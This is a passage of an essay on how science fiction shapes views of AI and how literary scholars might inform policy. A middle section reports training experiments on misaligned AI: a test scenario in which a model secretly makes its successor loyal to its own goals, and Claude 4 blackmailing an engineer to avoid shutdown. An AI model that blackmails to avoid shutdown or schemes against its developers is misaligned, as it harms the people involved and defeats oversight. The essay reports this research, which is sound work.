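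Neither the framing nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect by itself. People who consumed more science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the link was strong, particularly among those who already had science fiction in mind. Viewers of frightening series such as the Terminator films were also more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. But the researchers could not control what science fiction people had consumed, so the strong link is only a correlation. It could run in either direction, because people who already distrust military technology may prefer films that reflect that distrust.

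Other surveys give mixed evidence of such a link for AI in general. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults in 2015 and found that people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, after controlling for demographic differences. Paul Brewer and colleagues (2022) also surveyed Americans but found that science fiction viewing alone did not predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often discussed technology with other people supported it less.

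People also don't necessarily believe the stories they mention. In 2008 Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger reported on 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke, a criticism or a quick way to express a belief they already held. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming films for the public's fears, which lets them dismiss those fears without discussing them. Her point also applies to people who criticize references to the Terminator, since someone who mentions the film may have a sound objection to autonomous weapons and no better shorthand for it.

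Pintér concludes from this research that science fiction gives the public a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend heavily on context. Few experiments have tested how science fiction changes attitudes, and no studies have followed people over a long period. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments assigned texts at random, but the texts were news items, not fiction. So far, there is good evidence that science fiction gives people words and images for AI, but only weak evidence that it changes their views.

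### AI systems trained on stories

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Further training then teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant. If much of the pretraining text describes AI systems that lie or resist being shut down, the model may learn that AI systems behave this way and behave similarly itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

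Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which is far fewer than the leading models have. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, including characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about one per cent of artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other. The documents imitated formats such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

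The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own goals instead of its developers' goals. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. These therefore tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action at the following rates:

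| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly made a difference. The benefit of the good examples carried over to the textbook questions, while the harm from the bad examples was small and did not carry over. After all four models had received the same further training, the model given bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct later. The good examples still helped after this training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with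 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

This is better causal evidence than any of the research on human readers, because the experimenters controlled what the models learned from. It is less clear how much stories contributed, because the filter removed technical and journalistic discussion of AI as well as fiction, and the added documents were also a mixture. The main experiment therefore can't separate a novel's effect from a safety paper's. The researchers also trained each version only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

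Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested fiction's influence more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that its safety training had not prepared it for such situations, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI learned in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the expectations about AI most likely came from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing science fiction from the training text.

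Instead they added model-generated stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The stories did not deal specifically with blackmail, yet training on them made misbehaviour significantly less common. In a larger test, stories combined with other documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to those documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone.

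Training data other than fiction also worked. Misbehaviour fell to about zero after training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they tested a limited set of scenarios and don't know how well the methods will work on more capable models.

Both experiments found that adding good portrayals of AI helps, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment it helped far more than removing discussion of AI. The Royal Society report had also favored widening the range of stories over controlling them, but for the sake of human audiences. Dillon studies how people interpret the stories they read or watch, whereas these experiments tested the effect of stories in training data. She seems not to have discussed that effect, and none of the titles on her publication list is about it.

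A literary critic would recognise some of the open questions. Many of Anthropic's 12,000 stories describe an AI's inner life and the reasons for its decisions, because the researchers expected a model to learn more from these than from actions alone. Kutasov and colleagues do not yet know whether these descriptions matter, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

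## How would literary scholars contribute to decisions about AI?

In storylistening, the method that Dillon and Craig propose, a government department or advisory committee asks scholars what it can learn about a problem from existing stories. The scholars study a range of stories, and the department or committee considers their findings alongside its other evidence. Anthropic's researchers used stories for a different purpose, to change how a model behaves, much as campaigners use them to change how people behave.

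Experts would read the stories and summarise their findings for officials. After the Craig and Dillon lecture in Oxford, an audience member doubted that policymakers would have the patience for fiction. Dillon replied that nobody was proposing to make the prime minister read Jane Austen before a committee meeting.

In *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, Dillon, Craig and Tasker divide the uses of narrative in policy into storytelling to persuade and storylistening to inform. A health department is storytelling when it films a grateful patient to promote a vaccine, and storylistening when it studies the stories parents already exchange about the vaccine to learn how they understand the risk. The two are harder to separate in practice, because a scholar who chooses which stories a minister hears about can persuade through that choice.

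Dillon deliberately leaves empathy out of the case. She found little evidence that literature makes readers kinder, which is a claim many of its defenders make. She wrote a polemic against the idea, then toned it down for the book's first chapter. She and Craig accept that stories have emotional effects, but they want to know what else stories are good for.

### Four functions

Dillon and Craig reviewed theories of what stories do, from fields including literary studies, psychology, anthropology and the philosophy of science. They settled on four functions that matter for public decisions. Stories offer points of view, help form collective identities, act as models and help people anticipate the future.

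Points of view affect how people frame an issue: what they take the problem to be, whom they listen to and what evidence they look for. For AI, Dillon gives the example of stories about alien minds, which she recommended at Oxford as an alternative to the humanoid robot.

Dillon's interviews with AI researchers suggested that stories also help hold groups together. At Oxford she gave another example, the economist Robert Shiller's account of how a story created a collective identity around bitcoin. A regulator might study such stories to understand how a group of developers or users is likely to respond to a new rule.

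As a model, a story represents some parts of the world and omits others. Readers of Austen's novels can learn the social rules of middle-class life in early nineteenth-century England, but not much about war or colonialism. Dillon and Craig's example for AI is Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015), in which an artificial general intelligence runs a starship and makes its own judgements about its role in governing the passengers. They suggest in *Futures* (2023), a special issue of the British Science Fiction Association's journal *Vector*, that the novel could inform current decisions about automated systems in government as well as thinking about more advanced AI.

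Anticipation means widening the range of futures that people consider. Dillon and Olivia Belton used a collaborative storytelling game to examine assumptions about autonomous flight, although such games create new stories and storylistening mainly uses existing ones. Dillon also says that novels of the 1990s, such as Don DeLillo's, anticipated the financial fragility that became obvious a decade later. That example benefits from hindsight. Other novels described future crises that never came, and a finance minister in 1998 would have needed some way to judge which novels to take seriously.

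Narrative deficits arise when the best-known stories crowd out the rest, which can happen in any of these functions. When a member of the Oxford audience raised the commercial pressure to repeat past successes, Dillon answered that this is a reason to consult experts. She can talk about *Conceiving Ada*, an experimental film by Lynn Hershman Leeson that few other people know, as well as *The Terminator*. Craig added that stories in other languages could suggest quite different relations between people and software.

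An expert's own selection also needs checking. A scholar surveying economic ideas in fiction would have to be as fair to Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia *Looking Backward* as to the novels of Ayn Rand, a heroine of American libertarians. Dillon and her colleagues admit that many literary scholars would find this hard. Publishing a list of the stories considered, with reasons for leaving others out, would at least let critics see how the scholar chose them.

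Dillon and Craig want officials to have narrative literacy, not a literary scholar's expertise. Narrative literacy means understanding stories well enough to avoid false certainty and to know when to call in an expert. They compare it to carrying an umbrella without being able to model the climate. A narratively literate official who saw a red-eyed Terminator beside a news report on AI would ask why an editor had chosen the picture and what readers were likely to make of it, rather than dismissing it as fiction or assuming that it must mislead the public.

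### Can a novel be evidence?

The claim that stories are models depends on surrogative reasoning, or reasoning about a real system by studying something that stands in for it. Engineers do this when they test a model wing in a wind tunnel. Dillon and Craig explain how readers can do it with a novel by using the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's DEKI account of models, which is named for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation.

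A map, for example, denotes a region and exemplifies certain properties, such as a gap of ten centimetres between the dots for two towns. The key converts each centimetre into a kilometre, and the user imputes the result to the region, concluding that the towns are ten kilometres apart. In *Aurora*, the starship can denote the Earth, and it exemplifies a closed system whose inhabitants must reuse everything. A critic supplies the key by explaining how far life aboard corresponds to life on a planet. The reader can then draw conclusions about the collective rules a zero-waste society might need.

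A novel's key, the rule for translating what happens in it into claims about the world, is harder to check than a map's. Anyone can check a map's scale by measuring a road, but a novel's key comes from interpretation, and two good critics may disagree about it. The novelist also decides what happens. Settlers in *Aurora* die of a local disease because Robinson wrote it that way, so their deaths are not a test result, as a wing breaking in a wind tunnel would be. Dillon and Craig think the novel could lend further support to scientists' doubts about moving to another planet. It can show in detail what such a move would demand of people, but it gives no evidence that failure is more likely than the science already suggests.

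Dillon and Craig answer doubts about rigour by treating novels with the same caution as scientific models. They say decision-makers should ask what each one assumes, use it only where it fits, and compare it with others. Dillon adds a test she calls metonymic legitimacy. A metonym is a part that stands for a whole, and a story is metonymically legitimate if it fairly represents the wider pattern. One person's account of a death after a vaccination, for example, can distort a whole debate, and Dillon said the only real way to judge such an anecdote is to compare it with the wider evidence.

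This rule is sensible, but it limits one of the method's main attractions. Dillon and Craig say that stories let people reason about matters on which there is no scientific knowledge. In those cases, there may be no wider evidence to test the story against. A novel about superintelligence can suggest possibilities that a committee had missed, but the committee will struggle to tell which of them to take seriously.

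In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues that the genre is drama for a human audience, not a forecast, and that writers make machines human-like or autonomous because the drama requires it. Fictional AI is often a metaphor for social and political questions beyond technology, so people who take it literally get a distorted picture of what real systems can do. The editors of *Vector* make a similar point by quoting the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who said that "the future in science fiction is just a metaphor for now."

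Dillon could accept much of this, and she said herself at Oxford that a story about a robot is often not only about the robot. A labour ministry may still learn something from a story in which the robot stands for an exploited worker, but it should look elsewhere to find out what robots will be able to do. Hermann's argument counts most against Dillon and Craig's claim that science fiction stories about AI are models of possible futures.

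Some writers and readers dislike the idea of putting fiction to practical use. Vector's editors ask whether science fiction is "too prickly and mercurial to be grasped like a tool". Dillon and Craig answer that a useful story can still give pleasure. But the editors also suggest that the point of science fiction may be to question what counts as useful. Storylistening can accommodate such questioning only if the scholar is free to tell a ministry that it has asked the wrong question.

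### A worked case

A full case can start from Dillon's suggestion about alien and distributed intelligence and Craig's about welfare. The steps that follow are hypothetical, but Dillon and Craig recommend most of the stories used in them.

Suppose again that a ministry is deciding whether software should rank claims for welfare payments. Its first briefing is about whether a machine can do a caseworker's job, and is illustrated with a robot behind a desk. A literary scholar replaces the robot with Le Guin's "Vaster than Empires and More Slow", in which explorers find that a planet's plants form one connected mind, with no individual to talk to. With this story in mind, the ministry could look beyond the program to the application forms, databases, contractors, clerks and appeal panels around it. It might then ask whom a claimant should approach when the fault lies in the connections between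 them. Officials could check whether the problem is real by following a sample of disputed claims through the system.

To study collective identities, researchers would collect the stories that claimants and clerks tell each other. Claimants might say that the computer punishes anyone who reports a change in circumstances. If they believe this, some may stop reporting changes, whether or not the story is true. Researchers would use a survey and the ministry's records to find out how common the belief is and whether reporting has fallen.

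The scholar might choose Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" as a model. In the story, machines manage the world economy, and small errors begin to appear in different regions. Each regional manager sees only a local oddity, and the pattern emerges when someone compares the regions. The key would match the regions to local welfare offices and the errors to wrongly ranked claims. It would exclude the story's explanation, that the machines are acting on purpose for humanity's good. The ministry might conclude that individual appeals will not reveal a systematic fault, and test this by comparing error rates across offices and groups of claimants.

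For anticipation, the scholar could return to *Aurora* and ask how a machine's authority might grow. Among the research to consult alongside stories about automated government, Dillon and Craig list "Artificial Intelligence and the Sovereign-Governance Game" (2020), a chapter Dillon wrote with Michael Dillon for *AI Narratives*. Its title joins two ideas that political theorists often distinguish: sovereignty, the final authority to decide, and governance, the routine management of people and resources. The AI in *Aurora* starts with routine management. When the passengers turn on each other over whether to go home, it intervenes, using its control of the systems they all depend on.

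On this reading, a machine that manages well enough can acquire the power to decide without anyone granting it. For example, software that ranks claims has no legal authority to refuse one, but if clerks only have time for the top of the list, the ranking determines who gets paid. The ministry could run a pilot to measure how often clerks depart from the ranking and whether they do so less over time.

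The scholar would then report the questions without recommending for or against the software, and the ministry would weigh them alongside technical audits, legal advice and research on transparency. An experienced welfare lawyer might have raised several of these questions without reading Le Guin. Giving two teams the same brief, but only one of them the narrative evidence, and comparing the results would be one way to find out what the stories add, though nobody seems to have tried it.

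### Ways into government

Dillon and Craig want to use existing channels, such as advisory committees like SAGE and the reports that national academies write. During the pandemic, the UK government's chief scientific adviser commissioned the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, to study the long-term effects of Covid-19. Craig said that such a study could include storylistening. As a member of the government's AI Council, Craig also had her own channel for advice on AI.

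She also mentioned two official handbooks, the Aqua Book on the quality of government analysis and the Magenta Book on evaluating policy. A standard for narrative evidence in either book would give civil servants a basis for accepting or rejecting such evidence. Adding a standard might achieve more than a seat on one committee, since analysts across government use the handbooks.

Most advisers rely on evidence synthesis, which pools research. Dillon recommends it to honest brokers, but humanities scholars get little credit for doing it because universities reward original work. Some scientists are also wary of admitting other kinds of knowledge. Craig said that people involved with the IPCC seemed to fear this would weaken the authority of climate science.

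An online questioner at Oxford thought the framework was too static, because people create and change stories as they tell them. Craig replied that a government facing an emergency needs to know what it can learn quickly from stories that already exist. She accepted that public dialogues on policy would also have to consider the stories participants create as they talk.

### Trials on nuclear weapons and space

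Dillon, Craig and Tasker have tried the method on two subjects. The nuclear project, which had little time or money, began with interviews of seven practitioners about what they needed to know. An advisory board then commissioned ten papers of up to 1,500 words, each summarising an area of literature, for a workshop of researchers and practitioners.

Dillon and colleagues found that nuclear specialists form a fairly closed community in which a few narratives from the twentieth century dominate. In these narratives, nuclear weapons are a matter of strategy between stable nation states, separate from growing risks such as climate change. Specialists also pass on lessons through fixed accounts of single moments such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. The researchers raised questions about these habits but did not show that they had led to bad decisions.

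The space project was larger. According to the University of Bristol, it ran from September 2022 to October 2023, with the Government Office for Science as its main policy "client". The European Space Agency and the London Institute of Space Policy and Law also had representatives on the steering group, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Future uses of space* (2025). The team analysed policy documents and commissioned seven papers of 7,000 to 8,000 words, on subjects such as science fiction about terraforming and Indigenous visions of space. Most of the academics had never written a synthesis, so the team trained them. The papers informed a London workshop, held on 18 July 2023 according to the University of St Andrews' *Space policy storylistening workshop*.

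The resulting 55-page report, *Reading the Stars* (2024), is for people who decide space strategy. The project found that popular news coverage undersells Britain's strengths in space, partly because journalists fall back on a familiar story of noble failure. Fiction about the future suggested that UK policy should pay much more attention to networked sovereignty, in which authority does not rest with a single state. Stories about ships, space stations and colonies also suggested that small groups far from home quickly develop their own rules.

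The finding about news coverage is the easiest to test, because other researchers can examine the same articles. The point about distant communities draws on history as well as fiction, and historians could check it against real cases. The team found that summarising stories was often more useful than summarising what critics had written about them. This makes the method more original, but the findings rest more on new interpretation and less on research that other scholars have already examined. The advisory board checked the papers, but there was no independent peer review.

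The team's own example of an effect on decisions is an extended discussion of networked governance, but the team has not reported any policy that changed as a result. Craig thinks an urgent next step is to learn what helps officials engage with findings that disturb their assumptions.

According to the Bristol record, the final report would include case studies on nuclear weapons, AI and climate change, but no AI case study seems to have appeared. No government seems to have used storylistening for a decision about AI either.

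Since these projects, Dillon and her colleagues have placed storylistening within a wider campaign for plural, innovative and novel evidence, or PINE. *The Case for PINE* (2025) argues that governments should choose experts according to what a policy question requires, rather than consulting only economists about finance or only geologists about a volcano. On AI, this would mean consulting other experts as well as computer scientists. PINE depends less on stories than storylistening does, since a historian or an anthropologist could meet the need just as well as a literary critic.

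### Measuring ChatGPT's prose

Literary scholars can also study what AI systems write. In *The BS-meter* (2026), Dillon, the computer scientist Alan Blackwell and other colleagues studied ChatGPT's language, starting from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true. They compared 1,000 scientific publications with imitation scientific text generated by ChatGPT, and used the differences to build a statistical measure.

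The researchers then applied the measure to human writing. They tested the kind of political language that George Orwell criticised and, separately, the language of what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider pointless. Using the measure, they linked both to ChatGPT's style. Other researchers can repeat this analysis on new text, which makes it easier to check than the key to a novel. But the measure detects only style, so a false statement in careful prose could still pass.
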